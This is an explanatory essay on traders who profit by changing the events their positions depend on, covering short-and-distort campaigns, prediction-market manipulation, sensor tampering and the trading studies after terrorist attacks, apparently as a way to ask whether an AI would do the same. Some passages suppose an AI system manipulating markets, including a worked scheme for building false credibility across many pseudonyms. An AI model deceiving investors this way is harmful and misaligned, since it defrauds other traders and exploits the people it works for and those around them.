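Bass's first petition challenged a patent on Ampyra, a multiple sclerosis drug made by Acorda Therapeutics, and Acorda's shares fell by almost 10% that day. Later petitions often moved prices much less. This fits the profit condition, in which the gain depends on how far the act changes the odds. Investors had little reason to sell if they thought a patent would survive. Once they knew that Bass profited from falling prices, they also had less reason to treat a new petition from him as evidence that the patent was weak.

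Bass argued that bad patents keep drug prices high and that his petitions could succeed only against bad patents. Celgene, one of the companies he challenged, asked the Patent Office to dismiss the petitions as an abuse of the process. The office refused, reasoning that nearly all patents and patent challenges are motivated by profit. It later ruled against two of Celgene's patents and upheld Acorda's.

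Bass's argument is stronger than the defense of the Hovnanian deal because a neutral judge decided whether his patent challenge succeeded. The short position funded legal work that could benefit patients if the patent was invalid. His argument is weakened by the fact that a short seller can profit if the stock falls on the day of filing, even if the challenge later fails.

### Violence

On April 11, 2017, a man German authorities identified only as Sergei W. bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund, injuring a player and a police officer. DW's *Dortmund's Tuchel hails arrest of bomb attack suspect* reports that prosecutors said Sergei W. had bought put options on the club's shares the same day.

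The options cost about €26,000, and prosecutors said he hoped to make half a million euros, about nineteen times as much. IOL's *German man sentenced to 14 years in jail for bomb attack* (2018) reports that he also left letters pointing to Islamist terrorists, so he apparently expected someone else to take the blame.

The share price barely moved, and police arrested the attacker ten days later. His lawyer said he had meant to cause panic, not to hurt anyone. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

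### Control usually came before the position

The councilmen had their votes, Gates ran the mills and Reliant's group owned its power plants before the events they are accused of exploiting. They didn't have to find a way to influence events, so they needed only a financial stake in the outcome, which is much easier to get. Similarly, in the 142 American cases Aggarwal and Wu studied, the likely manipulators were corporate insiders, brokers, underwriters, market makers and large shareholders. Most of them used rumors or trades to move prices, however, so the sample is only indirect evidence about people who change events.

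GSO, Bass and Sergei W. did not start with such control. GSO had to buy its influence from Hovnanian, Bass used a procedure open to almost everyone, and Sergei W. used violence.

Solus and the court disagreed about the order of events at GSO. According to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Solus Sues GSO, Hovnanian Over CDS 'Manipulation'* (2018), Solus claimed that GSO had already bet on a default, was close to "massive" losses, and bribed Hovnanian to rescue the bet. On that account, the GSO case would resemble the charge against Reliant.

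The court found that GSO bought its swaps in anticipation of the deal. Ryan Mollett, a GSO manager, began to think about such a deal in February 2017, after seeing another company, iHeart, default intentionally. He searched Hovnanian's debt contracts for a default large enough to trigger the swaps but too small to bring down the company. GSO specialized in lending to troubled companies, but it still took about ten months, outside lawyers and a borrower that badly needed money to turn the idea into a signed agreement.

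Insiders may be even more common than these cases suggest, because their actions are easier to explain away. A manager who closes a mill can blame overproduction, and a power company can say that a plant needed repairs. If the manager hides the short sale in a friend's account, the closure may look like an ordinary business decision and never be recorded as manipulation.

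## What do short-and-distort campaigns show about influencing beliefs?

A trader with no control over a company can profit by changing what other investors believe about it. In a short-and-distort campaign, the trader sells the company's shares short, publishes a misleading attack on it, waits for other people to sell, and buys the shares back before they learn the attack was wrong. Suppose the trader shorts 100,000 shares at $50 and the attack pushes the price down to $46. The trader makes $400,000 by buying the shares back at that price. If the price returns to $50 a week later, the people who sold at $46 have lost $4 a share.

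A short-and-distort campaign doesn't change the company's real value, so the trader has to close the short position before the price recovers. The method therefore works best when readers cannot check the claim quickly.

In November 2007, Wall Street trader Paul Berliner sent other traders a made-up rumor about Alliance Data Systems, which processed credit card payments. The investment firm Blackstone had agreed to buy the company for $81.75 a share, and the rumor claimed that the board was meeting to discuss a lower price of $70. The SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, alleged that Berliner sold the shares short while spreading the rumor. Hartford Business Journal's *Short-selling trader settles with SEC* reports that he messaged 31 traders and that the share price dropped 17% in 30 minutes. The directors were on a plane, so nobody could reach them to get a denial.

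Berliner settled the following April and agreed to pay a $130,000 fine (Caulfield, 2008, *SEC Settles With Trader Over ADS Merger Rumors*). Manipulating share prices had been illegal for more than 70 years, but Compliance Week notes that the SEC had never before brought a manipulation case over deliberately spread false rumors. The Irish Times' *Securities trader charged over false rumours* explains that such cases are hard to prove because investigators must trace a rumor to its source and find documents to support the charge.

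Accusations of fraud take much longer to settle than a rumor about a board meeting, which a company can deny within hours. *Responding to activist short sellers*, a study in the Journal of Accounting Research, found that companies responded to only 31% of short sellers' reports. Share prices fell less when companies didn't respond, perhaps because companies ignore the reports that investors find least convincing.

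### Credibility and disposable names

An attack works only if investors believe it, and an author who is often wrong loses their trust. *Short and Distort* (2020), by the Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, analyzes this with a 1992 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque.

For example, suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing, so it trades at 50 cents. An unknown author publishes a negative report. Readers think the author is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator. They expect an honest author to be right 90% of the time and a manipulator only half the time, so they give the report a 70% chance of being right, and the price falls to 30 cents.

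If the report proves wrong, readers lower their estimate of the chance that the author is honest from 50% to about 17%. The author's next attack then lowers the price of a 50-cent share by less than 7 cents, instead of 20. Regaining that trust would take three correct reports in a row, but a manipulator who writes under a pseudonym can regain it immediately by choosing a new name.

Readers could protect themselves by ignoring every unfamiliar pseudonym, but they would miss some true warnings. Mitts points out that honest authors also have reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's ban on publishing or fear of an expensive lawsuit.

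### Mitts's study of pseudonymous attacks

Mitts collected 14,730 articles recommending short positions, all published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own research. He dropped any article that came within a week of another about the same company, and he left out companies worth less than $2 billion because their prices react more slowly to news. He then matched 1,720 pseudonymous articles with articles by named authors about companies of similar size, industry and volatility.

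Mitts found that share prices, adjusted for broader market trends, fell by about 1% around both pseudonymous and named articles. After the pseudonymous articles, the average loss shrank by nearly a third, from 1.06% two days after publication to 0.73% after five days. He found no such reversal after the named articles.

The options market showed a similar pattern. Compared with the targets of named authors, the targets of pseudonymous articles saw demand for put options rise relative to demand for call options on publication day. The count of outstanding contracts lags by a day, so Mitts concludes that somebody bought puts the day before the article appeared. Between the second and fifth days after publication, demand shifted towards calls, which gain value if the price rebounds. Mitts could not see who made these trades, but he argues that only the author, people the author had tipped off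 and possibly the website's editors knew an article was coming.

Reputation mattered much as the model predicts. The reversals and unusual options trading occurred when the author was new or had a record of articles without reversals. Pseudonymous authors were also more likely than named ones to stop publishing, especially once their articles no longer moved prices. This is consistent with their switching names, though Mitts found that named authors who had clearly lost their credibility also stopped publishing.

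His best-known result is an estimate of $20.1 billion in mispricing, or about $12 million per article. The total is how much more sellers would have received over the first five trading days if they had sold at the sixth day's price. Most of that money went to whoever happened to be buying, so the figure does not measure what manipulators earned.

### Carson Block's objections

Carson Block runs Muddy Waters, a firm that shorts companies and publishes reports on them. In *Distorting the Shorts*, Block (2022) objected that Mitts had mostly not studied short sellers. Seeking Alpha generally requires authors to disclose their positions, and only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles (21%) disclosed a short position. Prices did not rebound after those 359 articles.

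Mitts conceded in an interview that the true share might be 30%, according to Institutional Investor's *The DOJ's Short Seller Probe Was the Star of a Debate*. He suggested that some authors might have hidden their positions, tipped off other traders or taken money from a short seller. That is possible, since someone willing to mislead readers about a company might also mislead them about a position, but Mitts gave no direct evidence of this.

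Block also found that articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement accounted for almost all of the rebound. Shareholders often buy puts before earnings to protect themselves, so ordinary hedging could look like manipulation. Mitts did not match articles by how close they were to an announcement. But named authors also write around earnings, so earnings announcements explain the difference between the two groups only if pseudonymous authors write around them more often or write about different kinds of earnings news.

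The rebound also disappeared when Block lowered the minimum company size from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, and generally grew sharper when he raised it. This is odd if manipulation caused the rebound, because a single article should affect the price of a very large company less.

Mitts's only detailed example is weaker than it first appears. In November 2016, a pseudonymous author called SkyTides attacked Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. Insulet's shares fell 7% in three days and recovered within a week. Block showed that the shares of ten similar companies fell about 5% on average over the same three days. SkyTides also sent Block a tax form recording a profit of only $1,369.91 on Insulet options. But the other companies' shares had regained less than half of their losses when Insulet's had regained nearly all of theirs, and the form could not rule out trading by anyone else.

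Both Mitts and Block had conflicts of interest. Mitts had worked as a consultant for companies that short sellers targeted and for the Justice Department. Block made his living from activist short selling and was under federal investigation when he wrote his reply. According to the encyclopedia entry *Carson Block*, the authorities closed their investigations of him in 2024 without action. His main criticisms use Mitts's own data, which anyone can download, so readers can check them without trusting him. Even after these criticisms, there is good evidence that prices rebounded more after pseudonymous attacks on large companies, but much weaker evidence that the people who wrote the attacks were profiting from false claims.

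### Short sellers who were right

Short selling also gives people a financial reason to look for bad news. Investigating a company can take months, and an outsider who only publishes the results may earn nothing. An outsider who also shorts the stock makes money from the work if the company turns out to be worse than investors think.

In 2000, the investor James Chanos studied the accounts of the energy company Enron and concluded that it was reporting profits from long-term contracts years before the money arrived. He sold the shares short and discussed his doubts with a journalist at Fortune, which published a skeptical article in March 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December.

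German authorities sided with Wirecard, a payments company that was committing fraud, against its critics. In 2016, two short sellers writing as Zatarra accused the company of money laundering. In 2019, after the Financial Times reported accounting problems, Germany's financial regulator banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against journalists and short sellers. In June 2020, Wirecard said that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

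An honest short seller often wants to publicize their findings widely and buy back shares early, just as a dishonest one does. Publishing makes the price fall sooner, which matters because a short seller who is right about a company can still lose money if the fall takes too long.

### Hackable pacemakers

In 2016, the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first, so that it can fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. MedSec instead took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, for a payment that depended partly on Muddy Waters' profit from shorting St. Jude's shares.

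Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, warning that attackers could drain the devices' batteries or make them malfunction. It predicted that St. Jude might lose almost half its revenue for about two years. St. Jude's share price fell by about 5% that day, and the company denied the claims. Within a week, University of Michigan researchers showed that error messages Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crashed device also appeared on a working one that was not connected to a heart. St. Jude sued for defamation in September.

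But the main warning was partly right. In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that attackers could misuse the home transmitter that communicates with the implants, and St. Jude released a fix. That August, the agency approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack, and the predicted collapse in revenue did not happen.

The short position probably helped publicize a real flaw, but it also affected how MedSec disclosed the flaw. If MedSec had told St. Jude privately, the company might have fixed the problem before investors heard about it, leaving little to profit from. Publishing first was better for the trade, but it left patients with a frightening report and no fix. Muddy Waters did withhold the technical details that would have made an attack easier.

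### Andrew Left

Andrew Left published under the name Citron Research, appeared often on television and had a large following. Federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud in July 2024, and a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 counts and acquitted him on four on June 1, 2026. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* describes how he took positions before publishing, often using cheap options that expired within days, and placed orders in advance to close those positions.

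The founder of Citron Research used the method to raise share prices as well as lower them. According to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, in November 2018 he offered a fund manager the chance to "make some fast money" and asked for a thesis on why shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen too far. He bought call options that expired three days later, then told his followers that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected it to reach $165 before $120. The price rose from about $144 to $150. Within two hours, he sold everything he had bought before the post, for a profit of at least $960,000. The share price was back at $144 the next day.

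The law firm Fenwick notes that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue, and that some of his targets later faced regulators over fraud. The dispute was largely over what he told people about his own trading. His disclaimer said he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he should have said he would trade. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Block thinks the judge's jury instructions on this point were mistaken. Block's firm now warns readers that it may begin buying back "possibly all" of its short position as soon as it publishes.

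A quick sale is weak evidence of deceit, because a share can reach its proper price within hours. The message to the fund manager is stronger evidence, since it shows Left looking for an argument to support a quick trade. In late August 2026, he was awaiting sentencing and planning to appeal.

### Telling useful influence from harmful

Chanos and Berliner both made money when other investors became more pessimistic. Chanos would still have profited if everyone had known what he knew, but Berliner's profit depended on people believing something false. A useful test is whether the trader would still gain if investors knew everything the trader knew, including the trader's plans. Left's Nvidia trade does badly on this test because fewer people would have bought if they had known how soon he meant to sell.

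Regulators can't observe that directly, so they rely on false statements, secret positions and sudden reversals as evidence. The Wirecard case shows that regulators can mistake a true warning for an attack. The test also leaves out people who own no shares. Even if every investor had fully understood the St. Jude report, its timing could still have harmed patients.

An AI system that can write and post could influence beliefs without a factory, a vote or an accomplice, so this is probably the easiest outside route open to it. Credibility is harder to get, but a manipulator can produce it by using many pseudonyms. If it publishes three random predictions under each of a hundred names, about twelve names will have all three right, and it can abandon the rest. In the earlier example, readers who saw only one of those twelve records would think its author about 85% likely to be honest. The next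 attack under that name would lower the price of a 50-cent share by 34 cents, instead of 20.

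## What have prediction markets shown about bettors who change outcomes?

An event contract needs a rule for deciding who has won. A contract on the day's highest temperature in Paris, for example, names the weather station whose readings count. When the day is over, somebody compares the readings with the contract's terms and declares the outcome.

A bettor who wants to change the result can try to influence the event, the measurement or report of it, or whoever declares the outcome. In a market on the temperature in Paris, for example, a bettor can't warm the city but could heat the thermometer or pressure the people who make the ruling.

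Exchanges differ in who decides a contract's outcome. Kalshi settles its own contracts using the sources named in their terms. For many contracts on Polymarket, which runs on a public blockchain, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. If other users keep disputing the answer, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it.

### The event

On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." He told listeners he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. Bettors on Kalshi and Polymarket had put about $84,000 on which words would come up. Armstrong said afterwards that he did it spontaneously after a colleague posted a link to the market.

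Nobody has shown that Armstrong or his colleagues had placed a bet, so he had a way to influence the outcome from outside the market but no known stake in it. The method was unusually good because reciting the words took a few seconds and almost no effort, and it made the outcome certain.

In November 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges against Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz in *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting*. Prosecutors say the pitchers agreed to throw particular pitches in exchange for bribes from gamblers, who bet on those pitches. Front Office Sports reports that the Justice Department counted at least $450,000 in fraudulent wagers. The gamblers used sportsbooks, not prediction markets, but a bet on a single pitch has the same weakness as a narrow event contract.

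The charges remain unproven. Both pitchers and a third defendant deny them (Tupikova, *Emmanuel Clase Trial Opens in Brooklyn Federal Court*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the jurors told the judge that they could not agree, but they were due to resume deliberating the following week (TSN, *Jury in betting trial of Guardians’ Clase, Ortiz*, 2026).

George Santos, a former congressman with a fraud conviction, needed no accomplice because he bet on himself. Kalshi offered a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) sets out what the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, found:

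1. Santos began buying "yes" contracts on February 12. On February 22, he asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear to the speech. The price jumped, and he sold at a profit.
2. On February 23, he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price of "yes" fell. Hours later, he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and it rose again.
3. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying "no" contracts. On the day of the speech, he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he sold those at a profit too.

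Santos settled in July 2026. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* notes that he neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A short seller is an outsider who has to persuade investors that he knows something about a company. Santos didn't have this problem, even with his record, because nobody was better placed to know where he would be on February 24. Because he controlled the event, his statements were worth trading on, and he could profit from price moves in both directions before the speech.

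### The measurement or report

Polymarket used to settle its Paris temperature contracts on readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Those readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on the evening of April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on April 15 the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the afternoon and was falling. It then climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity reading fell sharply. No other station in the area recorded the spike.

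One bettor paid $119 for contracts that would pay out if the temperature passed 18°C on April 15, and made a profit of $21,398 (Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026)). The profit was about 180 times the bet. At those odds, tampering that worked one time in ten would still earn about $2,000 on average, before any penalty. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* reports winnings of about $34,000 for the two days.

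Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it had based the complaint on physical findings from one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. This evidence makes tampering likely, but it is less clear who did it. The April 15 winner bet about 20 times the account's usual amount and later deleted the account, but neither fact shows who was at the sensor. The popular story that somebody used a hair dryer began as online speculation. French authorities have apparently not announced an arrest.

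Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on these readings. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who reported the anomaly, warned that an error could be dangerous. Hallali watches the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies for clients there, and those policies pay out automatically under specified conditions. A less busy station might not have been watched as closely. Polymarket switched to a station at Paris-Le Bourget Airport on April 19.

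A contract can also settle on news reports, which gives bettors a stake in what a journalist writes. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. A Polymarket contract paid people who had bet "yes" if Iran struck Israel that day, but an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian said bettors pressed him to write that the explosion came from fragments of an interception, and that some threatened to kill him. He refused and went to the police.

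The Times of Israel put the amount bet at more than $14 million, though other outlets gave different figures. Fabian's account and the messages he published are the main evidence about who pressed him and why. They describe an attempt that failed. Fabian had not bet and had never agreed to judge the outcome.

### The ruling

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million. The two governments had not signed a deal, but the UMA token holders ruled "yes".

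Users accused one large holder of deciding the vote by casting about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the total, from several accounts. Polymarket conceded that the ruling went against its own guidance but refused refunds. Nobody has proved that the holder had bet on "yes". UMA voters lose part of their deposit if they vote with the minority, so some may simply have voted for the answer they expected to win.

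This voting system gives bettors a new way to influence results outside the market, because they can buy the tokens used to vote. The tokens keep most of their value if the ruling does not damage confidence in the system, so a vote may cost much less than the price of the tokens. The protection is therefore weakest when the bets are large compared with the cost of swinging the vote.

### Moving another market's price

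Some event contracts settle on the price of an asset. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin finishes a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A bettor who holds "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange in the last few seconds to try to raise the price to that level.

This is a borderline case because the bettor changes the outcome only by placing orders. It is trade-based manipulation of one market for profit in another, so a trading system that can only place orders could still do it.

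Suppose a bettor holds 50,000 "up" contracts, and a large purchase of Bitcoin raises the contracts' chance of paying out from 50% to 65%. The contracts are then worth $7,500 more on average. If the bettor loses $1,000 by selling the Bitcoin at a lower price, they still gain $6,500 on average.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, first posted in June 2026 and revised in November, models how dealers respond. Bitcoin dealers can see that somebody has bought an "up" contract, but they cannot tell whether the buyer plans to push up Bitcoin's price. They therefore treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as weaker evidence of good news and raise their price by less. That makes "up" contracts slightly less likely to pay. A manipulator can offset this by pushing up Bitcoin's price, but an ordinary bettor who paid the same amount for the contract cannot.

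The model also limits how often the manipulator acts. The more pushes dealers expect, the less each one moves the price. Pushes make Bitcoin easier to trade, because dealers have less reason to fear that a late buyer knows more than they do. But pushes also make the closing price less informative about what Bitcoin is worth.

After the contract launched on February 12, 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract's price was close to 50 cents, when pushing Bitcoin's price was most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news about Bitcoin should have lasted longer.

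The study then labeled as manipulated the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 in all. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when the late flow ran against it. The 821 accounts that the study counted as likely manipulators made $8.2 million in the labeled windows over two months and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million.

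Some of these numbers are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem. The study selected the 821 accounts because they had made money in the labeled windows, so their profits there are unsurprising. Upsets would also be more common after unusually heavy late buying if some buyers had real news. The price reversals and the timing of the Bitcoin orders are better evidence. A dealer hedging a position in the contract would normally trade Bitcoin gradually and would have little left to hedge once the outcome was nearly certain. These orders arrived in a burst at the end, even in windows that seemed decided.

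The strongest evidence comes from two changes in the contract's design. One is a longer window, which gives ordinary trading more time to move Bitcoin away from its starting price, so a small push is less likely to decide the result. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

On August 7, 2026, Polymarket also began using an average for the closing price instead of a single reading. A week later, it extended the average for the five-minute contract to the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price about a sixth as much as before. The unusual order flow largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favored side no longer won more often than normal. Over equal periods before and after the change, the profits of 921 suspected accounts fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Some of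 that fall would have happened anyway, because the study chose these accounts for their earlier winnings, but luck alone would not explain the change in order flow.

Even this unusually detailed record does not show how often manipulation occurs, because the study defined its label to cover one window in ten. The other cases are even less useful for estimating a rate, since they came to light through odd bets, public remarks, threats or an alert meteorologist. Nobody knows how many successful schemes looked like ordinary luck, or how many suspicious bets were innocent. The number of opportunities has also changed quickly, with monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket growing from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

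### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

People argued about this danger long before Polymarket existed. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing a Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political stability, economic growth and military activity in the Middle East. Examples of bets on its website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project as a market in terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

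Some critics thought betting on such things was simply wrong. Others feared that terrorists would profit by betting on their own attacks, or place misleading bets to deceive American intelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, replied that the planned bets were too small to reward an attack and that terrorists could already make far more in ordinary financial markets. He added that any bets they did place would reveal something about their plans. He also argued that misleading bets would attract better-informed traders, who would profit by correcting the price.

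This last argument has good support. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* describes a 2009 model in which Hanson and Ryan Oprea showed that a manipulator can make prices more accurate by increasing the rewards for informed trading. In laboratory markets, other traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them. Attempts to manipulate real prediction markets moved prices only briefly.

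But the argument assumes that the manipulator cannot affect the event. Suppose a contract has a 30% chance of paying $1 whatever the buyer does, and somebody buys 100,000 of these contracts at an average of 40 cents to make the event look more likely. The buyer loses $10,000 on average, which rewards the traders on the other side for their better estimate.

Now suppose the same buyer can raise the chance to 90%. The contracts cost 40 cents and are worth 90, so the buyer gains $50,000 on average. The sellers lose that money even if 30% was the best possible estimate for someone who didn't know the plan.

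Hanson's point about revealing plans applies here, because a large purchase might warn somebody, but the warning only helps if somebody understands it in time. The $119 bet in Paris seems to have attracted attention only after the temperature jumped. That case also weakens the argument that the sums are too small to motivate bettors to change outcomes, since a small profit can be enough when the act is cheap.

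### Current rules

American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026, CFTC staff advised exchanges that contracts depending on one person or a small group might carry a higher risk of manipulation. Their examples, quoted by InGame, include injuries, fights between players and officials' decisions during a game. The staff also expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time and investigate anomalies, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

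In September the staff went further, saying that contracts on whether somebody will say a word or attend an event are presumptively open to manipulation, and that exchanges must make a stronger case before listing them (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*). The Coinbase and Santos cases involved contracts of these kinds.

Kalshi's rules go beyond the law by banning anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence." Akin Gump points out that the ban applies even to traders who neither misuse secret information nor try to move a price. In the Santos case, by contrast, the CFTC relied on misleading statements as well as on Santos's control of the event. Like the ban on managers shorting their own company's shares, Kalshi's rule forbids the position without restricting the influence.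 Kalshi has used the rule to fine and suspend two political candidates who bet on their own races. It also found the Santos trades and referred the case to the CFTC, as Foley (2026) describes.

In March 2026, Polymarket announced a ban on trading by people who can influence an outcome. Such bans are hard to enforce against someone who bets through a friend, and an exchange may not know who had access to a sensor. Limiting the size of bets works without that knowledge. After the charges against Clase and Ortiz, Major League Baseball said its authorized sportsbooks would cap bets on individual pitches at $200 and stop customers from combining them with other bets.

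The CFTC can also prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, June 2026) proposed a new definition of "gaming", a rule on when a contract "involves" a listed activity, and changes to the procedure for making these findings. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the law and burdening themselves with needless procedure.

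Members of Congress have proposed stricter limits. A bill that Representative Ritchie Torres introduced in January 2026 would stop federal officials from trading on government decisions when they have inside information. The BETS OFF Act, which Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced that March, would ban contracts on war, terrorism and government actions, and on events whose outcome somebody already knows or controls. Read literally, the last category could cover many contracts, because somebody controls the outcome of most narrow events.

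From January 29, 2027, a new CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to link a winning account to a person who could influence the event. But the suspicious Paris bets were made on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators do not supervise.

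## Why do most human traders not do this, and would the same reasons restrain an AI?

Millions of people hold shares, options or event contracts that would pay them if something went wrong for somebody else, yet investigators have caught very few who made it go wrong. Either most people who could profit this way never try, or most who try are not caught. Two terrorist attacks help to test which explanation is right, because academics and regulators later searched the trading records for anyone who had known about the attacks in advance.

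### Trading before September 11 and October 7

On September 6, 2001, investors traded 25 put options on United Airlines' parent company for every call. On September 10, they traded six puts on American Airlines' parent for every call. Terrorists hijacked planes from both airlines the next day, and both companies' shares fell by at least 40% when the stock market reopened.

Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, compared this trading with almost twelve years of records for options on the 1,000 largest American companies. He took the most extreme of the four trading days before the attacks and checked how often other four-day periods had a day as extreme. The balance between bets on a fall and bets on a rise was ordinary, since about half of all periods had a more extreme day. But only about 4% of periods had a day with such heavy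 buying of puts. He concluded that the buying was consistent with someone trading on advance knowledge.

The 4% is less striking than it sounds, because a company would reach that level on average in two or three of the year's roughly 63 four-day periods. Poteshman also used the higher of two airlines' figures but compared it with periods for single companies. If the two airlines' options traded independently, at least one of them would reach that level in about 8% of periods. As a reason for caution, he noted that in November 2001, puts on American's parent outnumbered calls by almost eight to one three trading days before one of its planes crashed in New York. Investigators all but ruled out terrorism as the cause of that crash.

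Poteshman could see how many puts people had bought, but only the SEC and the FBI could find out who had bought them and why. According to the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official U.S. inquiry into the attacks, investigators examined more than 9.5 million transactions, questioned traders who had profited, and found an innocent explanation for every suspicious trade. A single U.S. investment adviser had bought 95% of the United Airlines puts on September 6 because it expected airlines to do badly. It also bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines' parent company on September 10, which somebody who knew about the attacks would have had no reason to do. Much of the trading in American puts followed a newsletter's recommendation, and 26 of the 28 buyers the SEC interviewed about those puts gave it as their reason.

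These interviews are much better evidence than the volume of trading. The 9/11 Commission's staff also doubted that al-Qaeda would have risked its most secret operation for a trading profit. The attacks cost at most $500,000, and the group's annual budget was about $30 million.

In *Trading on Terror?* (2023), Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner, and Joshua Mitts, who wrote the study of pseudonymous attacks on companies, raised a similar alarm about trading before the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. They found heavy short selling on October 2 in an American-listed fund that holds Israeli shares. Short volume that day was the 30th highest in 3,570 trading days since 2009. They also found more short selling in Tel Aviv, and more open positions in options on Israeli companies that expired just after the attack.

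A day with that much short selling comes about twice a year, so any five trading days have roughly a 4% chance of including one. Jackson and Mitts also cited as evidence a similar spike in April 2023, when Hamas had reportedly planned an earlier attack. They acknowledged that they could not link any trade to a particular person.

Their first draft also overstated the profit from new short sales of Bank Leumi, Israel's largest bank. It gave the figure as 3.2 billion shekels because it treated share prices as shekels, when the Tel Aviv exchange quotes them in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel. The correction cut the profit from about $865 million to $8.6 million, according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*. Globes' *ISA* reports that the Israel Securities Authority reviewed trading when the war began and again after seeing the study. It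 found nothing suspicious, and average short positions in Tel Aviv had fallen before the attack. L'Orient Today's *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7* reports that an exchange official said the Leumi position belonged to an Israeli bank with very strict compliance checks.

The authority examined only trading in Israel, not trading in the American fund or the options. One short seller objected that funds for several other countries had nearly the same proportion of short sales at the time, and that the data excluded trading on public exchanges. Jackson and Mitts had argued that ordinary market making was unlikely to explain so much short selling, because market makers would soon have bought back what they sold. The spike in the American fund therefore has no public explanation, but it involved little money and is weak evidence that anyone knew in advance.

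Trading on knowledge of an attack is easier than carrying one out, so attacks committed for a trading profit, such as the Dortmund bombing, are probably even rarer. But regulators search this thoroughly only after a catastrophe, not after an event like a factory closure. The two cases therefore suggest that spectacular acts are rare, but they are little evidence of how common less visible acts are.

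### What holds people back

Most traders have no way to influence the events that affect their positions. Someone who has shorted an airline's shares, for example, usually cannot ground its planes. An AI system that can only place orders is similarly limited, but only until the firm that owns it gives it other tools. The firm could give it an email account in an afternoon. The firm itself has lawyers, employees and money, so a lack of means restrains it much less.

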